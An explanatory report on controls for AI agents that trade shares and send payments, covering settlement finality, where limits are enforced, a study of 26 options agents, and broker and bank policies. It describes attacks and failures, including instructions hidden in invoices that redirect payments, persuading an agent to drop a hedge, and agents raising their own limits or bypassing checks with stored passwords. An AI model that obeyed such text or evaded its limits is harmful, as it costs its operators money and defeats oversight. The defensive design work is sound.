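# Limits and gates on irreversible actions by AI agents that trade and hold assets

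## Which actions of a financial agent can be undone

A financial agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as a broker's order interface, a bank's payment system or a crypto wallet. Older automated trading programs follow rules written beforehand, whereas an agent reads text and data and works out its next step as it goes. The people who run agents control them with limits, which cap amounts, and gates, which are checks that an action must pass before it takes effect. Some actions need stricter controls than others, because withdrawing a mistaken order that is still waiting at an exchange costs nothing, while a mistaken crypto transfer can lose the whole sum. Designers of these controls therefore start by identifying the stages of a trade or payment and who can still stop or reverse each one.

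Retail customers in the United States have had such agents since the spring of 2026. Public, an online broker, began rolling out its Agents on 31 March. Robinhood launched Agentic Trading for shares on 27 May, added options soon after and confirmed on 1 July that crypto would come next. Coinbase, a crypto exchange, introduced Coinbase for Agents on 11 June, and SoFi launched Composer in late June, just after it bought Composer Securities. These dates come from Finder, a consumer finance site. At Robinhood, the customer links an outside agent, such as Anthropic's Claude, to a separate account. According to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*, the agent can read balances, positions and order history and can buy and sell shares without asking first, and the customer is responsible for every trade.

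Companies face the same problem with larger sums. A hypothetical $1,000,000 treasury account holds $800,000 in cash and exchange-traded funds at a US broker and $200,000 in a stablecoin, a crypto token that its issuer promises to redeem at one dollar. An agent trades the funds and pays approved suppliers.

### A share purchase, from order to settlement

Suppose the agent sends a broker an order to buy 500 shares of a fund that trades at about $100, and the broker passes it to an exchange. The agent, the treasurer or the broker can cancel the order, normally free of charge, until the exchange matches it with someone else's. A limit order to buy at $98 or less may wait unmatched for hours, but a market order in a liquid fund fills almost at once, so a cancellation sent a moment later arrives too late. If only part of the order has been filled, cancelling stops the rest but doesn't undo the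 shares already bought.

Once an order has filled, it can be undone only if the exchange cancels the trade as "clearly erroneous", a narrow remedy that Nasdaq restricted further in 2022. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2022) gives Nasdaq's reasoning. Between 9:30 and 16:00 New York time, the Limit Up-Limit Down mechanism keeps trades in most shares inside a price band around a recent reference price. Nasdaq argued that a trade inside the band should stand because the band already blocks the worst prices. The filing's examples use bands of 10% either side, so $18 to $22 for a $20 share, though real bands vary by security. With that band, a buyer who pays $21.90, which is 9.5% above the reference price, cannot have the trade cancelled.

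Nasdaq will still review trades in securities outside the mechanism, such as rights and warrants, and trades that an exchange malfunction let through outside the band or after a trading halt. It will also review some trades where the reference price was wrong, for example when a spun-off company worth $10 a share opens at $50 because buyers mistake it for its parent. Trades before 9:30 and after 16:00 can also be reviewed, because no bands apply then. But the numerical tests all compare the trade's price with a reference price, so an order for 5,000 shares filled at the market price does not meet them, even if the treasurer wanted only 500.

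The time allowed for requesting a cancellation is also short. MIAX's *Clearly Erroneous Error Review or Appeal* (2023), the form its members use to request a review, must be submitted within thirty minutes of execution. Nasdaq officials can hear some requests about extreme prices for up to sixty minutes. Because a member firm makes the request, the treasury depends on its broker to file it, and a company that finds its agent's mistakes in an evening report is too late. Cancellation can also undo a trade that the company wanted to keep. Under FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, an officer of FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body, can declare a trade null and void, usually subject to appeal. If the agent keeps trading from its own record, which still includes the cancelled trade, it may sell shares it no longer has.

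Clearing comes next. For most US share trades, the National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC) steps in between buyer and seller. NSCC's *Disclosure Framework for Covered Clearing Agencies and Financial Market Infrastructures* (2026) describes the procedure. NSCC receives trade data from more than 50 venues, most of it already matched. Once it has validated a matched trade, it guarantees the trade and takes over the duties to pay the seller and deliver to the buyer, so the treasury no longer has an original seller to negotiate with. NSCC then nets the trades: for each broker and each security, it combines all the trades due on one date into a single quantity to deliver or receive. The treasury's 500 shares are now part of its broker's total.

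Settlement is the exchange of securities and cash. It becomes final once the parties can no longer revoke a transfer and the system can no longer unwind it. Under the international principles against which NSCC reports, a clearing house should define when a participant can no longer revoke an unsettled instruction and when settlement is final. At NSCC, a delivery is final for the selling broker once the securities move from its account at the depository to NSCC's, and that broker is paid even if the buying side fails to pay. The delivery becomes final for the buying broker later, generally when it is clear that NSCC has received payment or owes that broker money on balance. Until then, NSCC keeps ownership rights in the securities, which is one form of delivery versus payment. The cash moves between banks' accounts at the Federal Reserve at the end of the day and is final immediately.

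The National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC) processes mutual fund orders without guaranteeing them. If one side does not pay, NSCC can reverse the credit it gave the other side, or debit that side on the next settlement day. A treasury agent that switches from an exchange-traded fund to a similar mutual fund therefore also changes the rules on when its money is safe from reversal.

The time from trade to settlement depends on the jurisdiction. In the United States, most trades have settled one business day after the trade ("T+1") since 28 May 2024, according to the SEC's *New "T+1" Settlement Cycle*. The European Union still settles in two days, but its *Regulation (EU) 2025/2075* (2025) brings in T+1 from 11 October 2027, with exemptions for documented repurchase agreements and securities loans, among others. The United Kingdom moves from two days to one on the same date, according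 to its markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The UK government's *Mandating T+1 settlement in the UK* explains the draft law behind the change. The FCA supports a two-day cycle for units in UK investment funds from that date. Some European deadlines take effect earlier. From 7 December 2026, professional clients must generally send their allocations and confirmations by 23:00 Central European Time on the trade date, according to Legal 500's *Getting Set For T+1* (2026).

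These one or two days give the company no right to back out, because it owes the money from the moment of the fill, at the price of the fill. Staff can use the time to find an error, and because brokers commonly hold back unsettled proceeds from withdrawal, the delay slows down an agent that sells the funds in order to send the cash away. The trade publication Crypto Valley Journal is therefore half right at best when it describes settlement cycles as a safety net that gives institutions time for manual review and that blockchains remove. The description appears in its account of a report on AI agents by the exchange Bitget and the security firm SlowMist. European legislators shortened the cycle because they regard a longer wait as a source of risk to both parties.

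### Why a sale does not undo a purchase

The treasury can of course sell what its agent bought. That sale is a second trade at a second price, usually with somebody else. If the agent bought *Q* shares at price *b* and the company sells them at price *s*, then

loss = *Q* × (*b* − *s*) + fees,

and nobody knows *s* when the agent buys.

Suppose the highest offer to buy the fund's shares is $99.95 and the lowest offer to sell is $100.05, and the agent buys 5,000 shares at $100.05 when the treasurer wanted 500. Selling the surplus 4,500 at once costs 4,500 × $0.10 = $450, provided that buyers at $99.95 want that many. If the treasurer notices only the next morning, after the price has fallen by $2, the cost is 4,500 × $2.10 = $9,450. If the price had instead risen by more than $0.10, the company would have made money. Economic irreversibility therefore means that the company has carried a risk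 no one there chose to take, and that no later trade can cancel the result, whether it is a loss or a gain.

Reversing a trade costs more when the order is large, because a big sale pushes down the price it gets. A mistaken sale may also realise a taxable gain, which buying the shares back does not erase. Research on trading agents often omits even the simpler costs. Xia, You and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Trading*, found explicit transaction costs in the test protocols of 47 out of 80 systems. For the other 33, a good test result is weak evidence about an agent that often reverses its trades, since the test may not have charged it for doing so.

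After a bad purchase, the company still holds an asset worth roughly what it paid, so it risks losing only the difference, whereas with a mistaken payment it risks losing the whole amount.

### A stablecoin payment, from proposal to finality

A supplier sends an invoice for $20,000, and the agent proposes a transfer of 20,000 tokens. At this stage the payment is a short record of the network, token, recipient's address and amount. Anyone with authority over the wallet can correct or drop it at no cost.

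The next step is signing the transfer. Custody of crypto assets comes down to control of the signing keys. The network accepts any transfer with a valid signature and enough funds, even if it was signed by mistake. If a custodian or an exchange holds the key, the agent can only request a withdrawal, which may wait in a queue where staff can still cancel it. If the agent's own process can sign, there is no such delay unless someone builds one.

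The wallet broadcasts the signed transfer, which then waits to be included in a block. On Ethereum and similar networks, the key holder can try to replace it by signing a second transaction with the same sequence number and a higher fee, since only one of the two can take effect. This sometimes works, but the key holder has only seconds to do it and pays a fee even if it succeeds.

Crypto Valley Journal says transfers become final "within seconds", which is true of some networks. Ethereum adds a block about every twelve seconds, but its protocol takes roughly thirteen minutes to treat a block as final. A recipient may want to wait that long before shipping goods, but the delay gives the sender no right to withdraw a transfer that is already in a block.

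After that point, whether the treasury gets its money back depends on other people. The recipient may return it. The issuers of the largest dollar stablecoins can also freeze tokens at a given address, which stops a thief from spending them but does not by itself return them. The issuer decides whether to freeze tokens, usually at the request of the police or a court.

### Grading the actions

Bank payments fall between trades and crypto transfers in how easily they can be undone. The company's bank can stop a wire that it has not yet executed. After that, it can only request a recall, and the money normally comes back only if the recipient consents. Rules vary by payment system, and some allow a few days to reverse duplicate payments and wrong amounts.

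Token allowances are easy to misjudge, because no money moves when the agent grants one. The wallet signs a permission that lets another address, usually a contract's, withdraw tokens later, up to a stated amount. The treasury can set the allowance back to zero for a small fee, but it cannot recover what the contract has already taken. Many applications ask for an unlimited allowance so that the user signs only once. If the agent grants an unlimited allowance to pay the $20,000 invoice, it puts at risk all $200,000 in the wallet and any tokens of the same kind that arrive later.

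The table runs from the actions that are easiest to undo to those that are hardest.

| Grade | Action | Who can reverse it, and until when | What the treasury can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Read data | Nobody can recall information that has left the account | No money directly; confidentiality |
| 1 | Place or cancel an order | Agent, treasurer or broker, until the fill; a cancelled order can go in again, at the back of the queue | Usually nothing; a missed price |
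| 2 | Hold a filled trade | The treasury can offset it at the market price; an exchange can cancel it in rare cases | Price change, spread and fees |
| 3 | Send a bank payment | The bank, before execution; afterwards the recipient must consent | Up to the full payment |
| 4 | Send a crypto transfer | The key holder, before a block includes it; afterwards only the recipient can return it | The full transfer, within seconds or minutes |
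| 5 | Grant a token allowance | The key holder can revoke the unused part at any time | Up to the wallet's whole balance of that token |
| 6 | Change the agent's own limits | An administrator can restore the old limits, but not what the agent did in between | Up to the whole account |

Changing a limit is in the last row, even though the setting is easy to change back, because it affects how much every other action in the table can cost. For example, a daily payment cap of $20,000 does not effectively constrain an agent that can raise the cap to $200,000 itself.

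The order of rows 3 to 5 is debatable, and the grade does not depend on the amount of money involved. Having $800,000 in a single falling fund matters far more than a final transfer of $5. Actions in the top two rows can also do harm. Cancelling a stop-loss order, which would have sold a falling fund automatically, takes one click and can be reversed, but it leaves the position unprotected. Reading data moves no money, but it is how an outsider's text reaches the agent.

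### Four kinds of failure

An agent can arrive at a wrong irreversible action in four ways.

- A mistaken action has the wrong amount, unit or asset: the agent pays $20,000 on an invoice for 20,000 yen.
- A steered action follows text or data that somebody manipulated, such as an invoice with a hidden instruction to pay a different address.
- A stale action was right when the agent checked it and wrong when it executed: an order for 2,000 shares at $5 costs $100,000 instead of $10,000 if a one-for-ten share consolidation has meanwhile lifted the price to $50.
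- Runaway repetition is an action that would be acceptable once and that the agent carries out again and again.

They call for different checks. A cap on payment size catches many mistaken amounts, but not a steered payment of the right amount to the wrong address. It also misses repeated payments that are each below the cap. According to Crypto Valley Journal, the Bitget and SlowMist report describes agents executing dozens of transactions a minute. At 24 payments of $500 a minute, the treasury's $200,000 in stablecoins would be gone in under 17 minutes. In the brokerage account, the loss is slower and harder to see, because no single trade would have seemed worth stopping. Buying and reselling 1,000 shares across a ten-cent spread costs $100, so an agent that does this 200 times in a day has spent $20,000, or 2% of the company's money.

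## Where the limits are enforced and who answers for them

How well a cap on payments holds depends on the software or firm that applies it. The treasurer of the example company can write "never pay more than $20,000" in the agent's prompt, build the same limit into the agent's code, or have a bank, broker or wallet refuse any larger payment. An agent that makes a mistake, or that somebody manipulates, can get past some of these limits but not others.

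The weakest kind of limit is an instruction to the model. Finder reports that the builder of a bot called Lobstar Wilde launched it with $50,000 and an instruction to "make no mistakes". Days later, on 22 February 2026, the bot tried to send a small crypto tip to a stranger on X and instead sent everything it held, about a quarter of a million dollars by its own account. Such an instruction cannot stop a transfer, because it affects the model's output only alongside everything else the model has read, and the wallet signs whatever the model submits.

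### Six places to put a limit

| Place | Information available there | Who can change the limit | If it fails | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Everything the model reads, including outsiders' text | Whoever edits the prompt; outsiders can argue against it | The action goes ahead without an error message | Agent's builder or user |
| Agent's own code | Each tool call and the agent's own records | Developers, and the agent itself if it can edit its files | A skipped check lets the action through | Agent's builder or user |
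| Separate policy engine | The full proposal, the mandate and totals across all accounts | An administrator whose login the agent lacks | Nothing executes, if the engine holds the only credential | The company or its supplier |
| Broker or exchange | Orders at that firm; the broker also has the customer's positions | The broker or exchange; the customer, within the settings on offer | A missing limit lets through any order the account can afford | Broker or exchange |
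| Custodian | Withdrawals from the accounts it holds | Company administrators, through the custodian's procedure | Withdrawals stop, or staff release a wrong one | Custodian |
| Smart-contract wallet | Token, amount, recipient and other data on the blockchain | Holders of the administrator keys, or nobody | A flaw can release the funds or lock them in | The company sets it up; the network runs it |

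The prompt is still useful for guidance that is hard to program, such as "avoid funds that duplicate what we already own", and it takes little effort to write. But the model receives invoices through the same channel as the treasurer's rules, so an instruction hidden in an invoice could override those rules.

A limit in the agent's own code is sturdier, because a function that rejects payments above $20,000 will do so whatever argument is made for the payment. But many agents can also run commands and edit files. If the agent can change the figure in the settings file, or find the bank key and send payment requests to the bank directly, the function mainly protects against honest mistakes.

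A policy engine is a separate program that checks each proposed action against the mandate, the written statement of what the agent may do. It has access to more information than the other five. For example, a $50,000 daily limit on money leaving the company, counting bank payments and stablecoins together, can be enforced only where both totals are available, and neither the bank nor the wallet has the other's figures. But the company must keep the engine running, and one wrong rule in it affects every action.

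A broker's rejection binds every agent and program that uses the account, but the broker doesn't know what the company intended to order. The mistaken order for 5,000 shares instead of 500 costs $500,250, and a check for sufficient funds would not stop it if the account held that much cash.

Custodians and smart-contract wallets enforce limits close to the point where a transfer is signed. A custodian holds its clients' keys, and its staff can call the treasurer about an unusual withdrawal, but a fraudster can also call the staff and try to deceive them. A smart-contract wallet is a blockchain account whose rules are a program that the network's computers run. It can block transfers above 20,000 tokens or to addresses not on an approved list, but it cannot check whether a supplier delivered the goods. These limits hold even if an attacker takes over all of the company's servers, as long as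 the administrator keys are kept elsewhere.

Having several limits gives the company more protection than one only to the extent that they fail independently. If the same login controls the policy engine and the wallet's settings, anyone who steals it can turn off the limits in both.

### Proposal, check and execution

The basic arrangement separates choosing an action from carrying it out. For the $20,000 supplier invoice it works like this:

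1. The agent submits a complete action as a structured record with the source account, token, network, recipient's address, amount, invoice number and expiry time. "Pay the supplier" would be incomplete, because some program would still have to pick the address after the check.
2. The policy engine gathers its own facts. It takes the balance from the wallet, the supplier's address from the approved list and the day's earlier payments from its own ledger. If it relied on the agent's figures, a steered agent could get a payment through by misstating the balance.
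3. Fixed rules return one of three answers: allow, refuse or ask a human. The rules are deterministic, which means that the same inputs always give the same answer, so staff can test them beforehand and reconstruct any decision later.
4. If the answer is "allow", the engine signs and sends exactly that record, with a credential that the agent has never had. A change to any field needs a new proposal.
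5. The engine subtracts the payment from the day's allowance before it checks the next proposal. Suppose the daily cap is $50,000 and the company has already paid $40,000. Two proposals of $10,000, each checked against the same $40,000, would both pass and bring the total to $60,000.

The check on payments works only if the agent has no credential that lets it pay without passing the check. The agent can keep a key that reads balances and prices, but if its browser also stores a bank password, it can bypass the check. A second language model may help by flagging suspicious invoices, as long as it can block payments but cannot approve any that have been refused.

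This arrangement lets some bad payments through even when it works perfectly. For example, a $20,000 payment to an approved supplier for goods that never arrived satisfies every rule above. The limits cap the size and frequency of such payments, but the company still needs someone to match invoices with deliveries.

### What 26 options agents enforce

As far as public documents show, few agents that trade options follow this arrangement. An option is a contract that gives its buyer the right to buy or sell shares at a fixed price, and its seller takes on the matching obligation. In *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, Wang and Saxena (2026) examined which safeguards the available agents enforce and how much each agent could lose. They found 765 distinct projects through six searches of GitHub, where developers publish code. A keyword filter left 468, and they read those to identify 215 in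 which a language model makes, proposes or blocks options decisions.

They then scored 26 systems in detail: all eight broker interfaces for agents that they found, both academic systems, all seven open-source projects with at least 20 stars (GitHub's measure of popularity), and nine less popular projects picked for variety. For each of 18 safeguards, they recorded whether the system enforces it outside the model, leaves it to the model or to an optional setting, or does not document it.

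| Group | Systems | Can place orders | Can act with no mandatory human step | Can reach unbounded loss | Enforce a pre-trade limit outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker interfaces | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Open source, 20 stars or more | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Open source, picked for variety | 9 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Academic | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 26 | 22 | 17 | 13 | 10 |

The total of 10 out of 22 probably overstates how common pre-trade limits are. Six of the ten come from the hand-picked group, which Wang and Saxena warn can't be used to show how common a safeguard is. Without that group, the count is 4 out of 15. Their definition of a pre-trade limit also includes mandatory human confirmation, which seems to be how Interactive Brokers and TradeStation qualified. Both require the customer to approve every order, but the customer can still approve one with unlimited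 potential loss.

"Unbounded loss" here means selling an option without holding the shares, or a second option, that would cover the obligation. The loss on an uncovered call option (a right to buy) has no upper limit because the share price has none. Four of the 13 systems that can reach unbounded loss cap order size, but such a cap doesn't help much. An attacker can expose the agent to this loss without changing the direction of its bet, by persuading it to drop the protective half of a two-part trade. Telling the agent, truthfully, that this half seldom pays out may be enough to persuade it.

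None of the 26 systems authenticates the news and other text it reads, and none compares its market data with an independent source. An order steered by false text or market data will therefore pass if it fits within the size limit.

The individual systems show why it matters where a check is enforced. Webull's server includes controls on order value and quantity, but the code that handles options orders never calls them. At tastytrade, an order needs a token from a trial run, but the agent that requests the token can also redeem it, so the step stops careless orders but not an agent that has been steered into placing one. The open-source lumibot relies almost entirely on rules in the prompt and on settings that its operator may leave off. Alpaca's server for agents has no check for uncovered options, but agents still can't sell them there because the brokerage behind the server rejects them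 for every customer.

FINRA requires brokers to review each customer's experience and finances before approving them for particular kinds of options trading. At most brokers, an agent inherits its customer's approval, although that review did not cover the software. Wang and Saxena's main recommendation, which Alpaca's example supports, is that brokers approve the agent separately and exclude uncovered selling. By their count, this would remove the possibility of unbounded loss from six of the eight broker interfaces without changing any agent's code.

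The scores are based on documents as they stood at one moment, so an undocumented safeguard earns no credit and a documented one counts even if somebody has switched it off. One person scored the first systems, a language model assisted with the 13 added later, and nobody has measured whether a second scorer would agree. The study also assumes the most permissive configuration that the documents allow, including the highest options approval, which many customers do not have. It does not cover proprietary trading firms, and Wang and Saxena found no public report of an actual loss by an autonomous options agent. The scores therefore support a claim about what brokers have left possible, but give little indication of how often it will happen. The treasury in the example can avoid the problem by leaving options out of its mandate and asking its broker to disable them.

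### An investing system with a fixed core

An agent that revises its own instructions creates a further risk, because it may conclude from a few profitable weeks that its limits are too tight. In *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing*, Feng, Lau and colleagues (2026) built Steward, a system in which these revisions cannot change the limits. Its nine language-model agents trade US shares and funds through a brokerage interface without a human in the loop. Four of them analyse news, company filings, economic data and prices, and a Portfolio Manager turns their reports into target positions.

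The Portfolio Manager never writes an order. It names a security, a target weight of at most 20% of the portfolio, a level of conviction and a condition that would prove the idea wrong. Ordinary code then works out the number of shares. It uses a stop-loss price, or stop, and the position is the smaller of two quantities:

shares = min( *w* × *E* / *p*, 0.005 × *E* / (*p* − *s*) ),

where *E* is the value of the account, *w* the target weight, *p* the purchase price and *s* the stop. The second quantity holds the loss at the stop to 0.5% of the account.

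The treasury's $800,000 brokerage account might buy a fund priced at $100, with a target weight of 20%. If neither the Portfolio Manager nor the price analyst has set a stop, the code places it two "average true ranges" below the purchase price. The average true range measures how far the price typically moves in a day. If it is $2, the stop is $96. The weight would allow 1,600 shares and the $4,000 loss budget allows $4,000 / $4 = 1,000, so the system buys 1,000. If a model proposed a stop at $99.50, the loss budget would allow 8,000 shares. But the code moves a stop further away if it is less than one range from the purchase price, and the 20% weight would in any case limit the purchase to 1,600 shares. The account can still lose more than $4,000 if the price opens below the stop. For example, it would lose $10,000 if the fund opened at $90 after bad news.

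A set of blocking rules comes next. The code refuses a purchase if

- it would make the cash balance negative;
- it would take a single position above 20% of the account, a sector above 40% or net exposure above 90%;
- it has no stop;
- the account has already lost 3% that day.

A Risk Manager, also a language model, reviews the remaining plans. It can reject or shrink them but cannot restore a purchase that the code blocked. If it crashes or returns a malformed answer, the system rejects the plan.

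Every quarter, another model reviews the system's results and proposes additions to the agents' prompts. Each proposal is a form that must name an agent from a fixed list, which excludes the Risk Manager and the agent that reviews existing positions. The form can edit only prompts, so proposals can't change the sizing code or blocking rules. A separate program checks each proposal against twelve conditions before applying it and can reverse it afterwards.

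Feng and colleagues ran Steward for 102 trading days on a paper account, with current prices and news but no real money. They describe this as a live deployment. When one sector fell 24.6%, the system lost 0.3%, and when they replayed recorded inputs with planted instructions, no agent followed one. In their historical simulation for 2015–2026, the core reduced the largest fall in value under all 50 random ways of choosing purchases. But a rule that keeps part of the account in cash and sells falling positions would be expected to soften crashes, and the measure leaves out the gains that such a rule gives up.

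The design's main merit is that nobody has to trust the model to leave its limits alone. However, it protects only against changes made through the proposal form. A developer can still edit the core directly, as could an agent with write access to the server. A company that copied Steward would have to restrict both kinds of access.

### What the market rules require of brokers

US law required brokers to control some trading limits themselves long before language models could trade. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010 and first enforced it against Knight Capital after its 2012 trading failure. The rule applies to broker-dealers with access to an exchange or to an alternative trading system, a private venue that matches orders. They must reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, as well as orders that appear erroneous because of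 their price or size or because they duplicate others. They must also limit who can use their trading systems and immediately send reports of executed trades to surveillance staff. The controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with a narrow exception for other registered brokers, and the chief executive must certify them every year.

This is a legal requirement for a limit outside the model. A broker cannot meet its duty by relying on a check in a customer's agent, because the broker does not control that check.

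The rule applies whether a person or an agent composed the order. When a customer's agent sends a share order that reaches an exchange, the firm that provides access to the exchange must filter the order. Many retail brokers pass orders to a wholesaler, a trading firm that often fills them away from any exchange, and the rule may not cover those orders. More important for the treasurer, the thresholds protect the broker and the market rather than the customer, so the mistaken order for 5,000 shares would pass if the account could pay for it. The rule does not cover bank payments or stablecoin transfers at all.

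The European Union's counterpart, Delegated Regulation 2017/589 (usually called RTS 6), applies to investment firms that engage in algorithmic trading and is more detailed than the American rule. A firm must test its algorithms before using them and review them every year. It must apply price collars and maximum values and volumes to each order before sending it, and cap the number of messages it sends. A throttle must halt a strategy after a set number of repeated executions. Staff must monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of the triggering event, and must be able to cancel all open orders at once.

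RTS 6 probably does not cover most agents that customers connect themselves. The company in the example is not an investment firm, and its agent is not the broker's algorithm. The broker would have to apply pre-trade controls to the agent's orders if the company had direct electronic access, which lets a client send orders straight to a venue using the broker's trading code. An ordinary app or programming interface generally does not count as direct electronic access, because orders go through the broker's own system. If the broker supplied the agent and let it choose the orders, the case for applying RTS 6 would be much stronger.

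### What customers accept at four platforms

Where the rules do not determine who bears a loss, the contracts put it on the customer. Finder compared the published disclosures of the platforms that now offer agents to retail customers.

| Platform | What the customer accepts | Built-in safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood, Agentic Trading | All risk for the agent's trades; Robinhood does not control, supervise or audit the agent | Separate account that the customer funds; a notification for each trade; support staff can compare the instruction with the agent's action; the customer can disconnect at any time |
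| Public, Agents | Sole responsibility for judging the strategy and checking the instructions | Customer approves each agent before it starts; all actions stay inside the brokerage's own environment |
| SoFi, Composer | The final decision on every trade, and the risk of departing from the strategy's logic | Customer sets the trading rules beforehand and can test them on past prices |
| Coinbase, Coinbase for Agents | Full responsibility for trading; the output may be wrong or incomplete | Separate sub-account; customer sets a capital limit, permitted assets and a maximum trade size |

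The platforms' safeguards do different jobs. Coinbase applies its caps before each trade and has compared its design to handing over a gift card. Robinhood's separate account limits the total the agent can use. If the treasurer moves $50,000 into it, the agent can't reach the other $750,000. Robinhood sends notifications after the trade, when the treasurer's company already owes the money. Approval at Public happens once, before the agent starts, so it catches a bad plan better than a problem that comes up later. SoFi's customers set the rules in advance, which reduces surprises but also limits the judgement that makes an agent attractive. Webull connects the agent to the customer's main account, and its disclosures don't mention a separate one.

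The details change quickly and do not always agree. Robinhood's agents connect through the Model Context Protocol, which LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) describes as an open standard for linking agents to outside services. According to Wang and Saxena, Robinhood's support page allows agents to buy options but not sell them, while the order tool's documentation also permits some kinds of covered selling. A customer who relied on the support page might allow more than they intended. Public's server for outside agents, which Wang and Saxena found had no pre-trade limit, appears to be a different product from the Agents in the table.

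The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) replaces missing assets when a brokerage firm fails, up to $500,000 per customer, of which at most $250,000 can be cash. It does not cover a fall in an investment's value or losses from bad advice. If the agent buys the wrong fund at a solvent broker, no assets are missing, so SIPC pays nothing. If the broker failed and the treasury's entire $800,000 were missing, SIPC would replace at most $500,000. It would not cover the stablecoins in the company's own wallet, because no broker holds them.

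The brokers have a reasonable argument for these terms. The customer chooses the agent, writes its instructions and can switch it off, while the broker cannot inspect another company's model. If brokers had to answer for every decision a connected agent made, they would probably allow few agents or none, and customers who want the service would lose it. Finder reports that Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, presents agents as a way to give ordinary traders tools that institutions already have. Kraken, a crypto exchange that plans to build its next app around agents, says it will keep a human involved.

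But a broker can limit an order without understanding the agent that wrote it. Robinhood and Alpaca already refuse uncovered options, whatever the agent's reasons. It seems fair for the customer to bear the consequences of a poor investment choice and for the broker to be responsible for the order path it built, including a risk control that its own code never calls, but the current terms do not divide responsibility this way.

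### FINRA, the House letter and the SEC

American regulators have so far relied on existing duties. The SEC and FINRA have both stated that a registered firm's obligations stay the same when it uses generative AI, according to Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025). SEC chairman Paul Atkins repeated the principle in May 2026, saying in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* that firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy and that the agency will not dictate which models they use.

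FINRA's annual oversight report for 2026 treats agents as an emerging risk. Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) summarises the report's advice on false output presented as fact, on bias from old or skewed data, and on whether firms' cybersecurity programmes cover outside suppliers' AI tools. According to Finder, FINRA warned that a badly designed reward function, the measure of success an agent is built to maximise, could lead the agent to make decisions that hurt investors. FINRA expects firms to have a framework for supervision, governance or model risk. On 27 January 2026 a senior FINRA official, Greg Ruppert, also asked member firms to describe how they use agents, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026). FINRA is still collecting examples, so it probably does not have specific limits in mind yet.

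All of this addresses firms that use agents. It is much less clear what happens when a broker provides the account, another company supplies the model and the customer connects the two. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), a personal blog post drafted with AI help, asks who "deployed" the tool in that case.

In a letter dated 23 June 2026, a group of House Democrats (Foster and Sherman, 2026) asked the SEC 13 questions, including whether a customer's choice of an outside agent reduces the broker's duties, such as supervision, best execution and acting in the customer's best interest. They also asked when an agent's developer must register as a broker or adviser, and whether the SEC has required funding limits, position limits, order-size limits or approval procedures. Another question concerned herding, in which agents trained on similar data make the same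 trades at the same time and amplify a market fall. The letter urged the SEC to revisit its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive technology, which it withdrew in 2025.

The members' strongest point is that people who trade through a registered broker reasonably expect certain protections, and a disclaimer that calls the agent a third-party tool leaves them unsure which ones still apply. The letter does not show that customers have lost money, and the members acknowledge that agents may help investors make faster and better-informed decisions.

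They asked for answers by 31 July. Finder knew of no public reply when it compared the platforms' terms, and elmerdata.ai found none on 13 August. The SEC may have replied privately, and it has no obligation to answer such a letter. The signatories belong to the minority party and wrote as individual members, so the letter does not carry the authority of the House Financial Services Committee. For a company choosing its controls now, this means no one has told its broker to set a limit for agents beyond the general rules.

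### Banks that refuse outside agents

Several large US banks have taken the opposite course from the brokers. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) lists what four institutions did in October 2026, a few weeks after Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant that can act on websites for its user:

- JPMorgan Chase said on 13 October that it would not allow outside agents to act in customers' accounts.
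- Charles Schwab said on 16 October that it blocks agents that try to move clients' money, some 10 to 20 times a week.
- Citigroup said the same day that outside agents may not log in to accounts or make transactions on its platforms.
- Wells Fargo chose not to block them. Under terms that take effect on 24 November, customers use agents at their own risk, and the bank treats every transaction by an agent as authorised.

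Morgan Stanley has also started blocking outside agents, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*, which draws on reports by Reuters and Axios. Bank of America is restricting them while it works out who should bear the cost of unintended payments. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a human to authorise any money leaving an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*.

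The banks' security argument is that an agent that logs in with the customer's password holds the credential that executes payments, and the bank's systems cannot distinguish it from the customer. The agent has all the customer's permissions, no limits of its own and no separate record of its actions. The bank therefore cannot give the agent a lower payment cap than the customer's or cut it off without also cutting off the customer.

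Banks could also lose money if agents can move customers' cash. Household current accounts pay roughly 0.1% interest on average, while alternatives pay from 3.3% to 5%, and an agent could move idle cash automatically. A customer who moved $100,000 from 0.1% to 3.3% would earn $3,200 more a year, which the bank keeps if the cash stays. National Law Review cites an estimate that such transfers could cost banks $47 billion a year. A bank that worried only about passwords could offer agents a separate connection with a small payment limit. The connections that banks now permit or plan are read-only, which would suit a bank trying to protect either passwords or deposits.

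There is little evidence of harm so far. Axios reported that some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act beyond their users' instructions, but neither its report nor Reuters' confirmed that a customer had lost money, and Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. The banks may still be right to act early, because completed payments are hard to recover.

Blocking agents does not settle who pays if one gets through. From 1 January 2027, JPMorgan's updated agreement will treat a customer who gives an agent access as having authorised everything the agent does. The bank that refuses agents, the bank that admits them and the brokers all take this position.

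Federal rules on access to bank data might eventually change the terms. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule that would have required banks to share customers' data with authorised third parties through dedicated interfaces, but a court suspended its enforcement. The bureau sent a revised proposal for White House review in August 2026 and has not yet settled whether banks may charge for access or who counts as a customer's representative. The rules concern access to data, however, which does not include the right to send payments.

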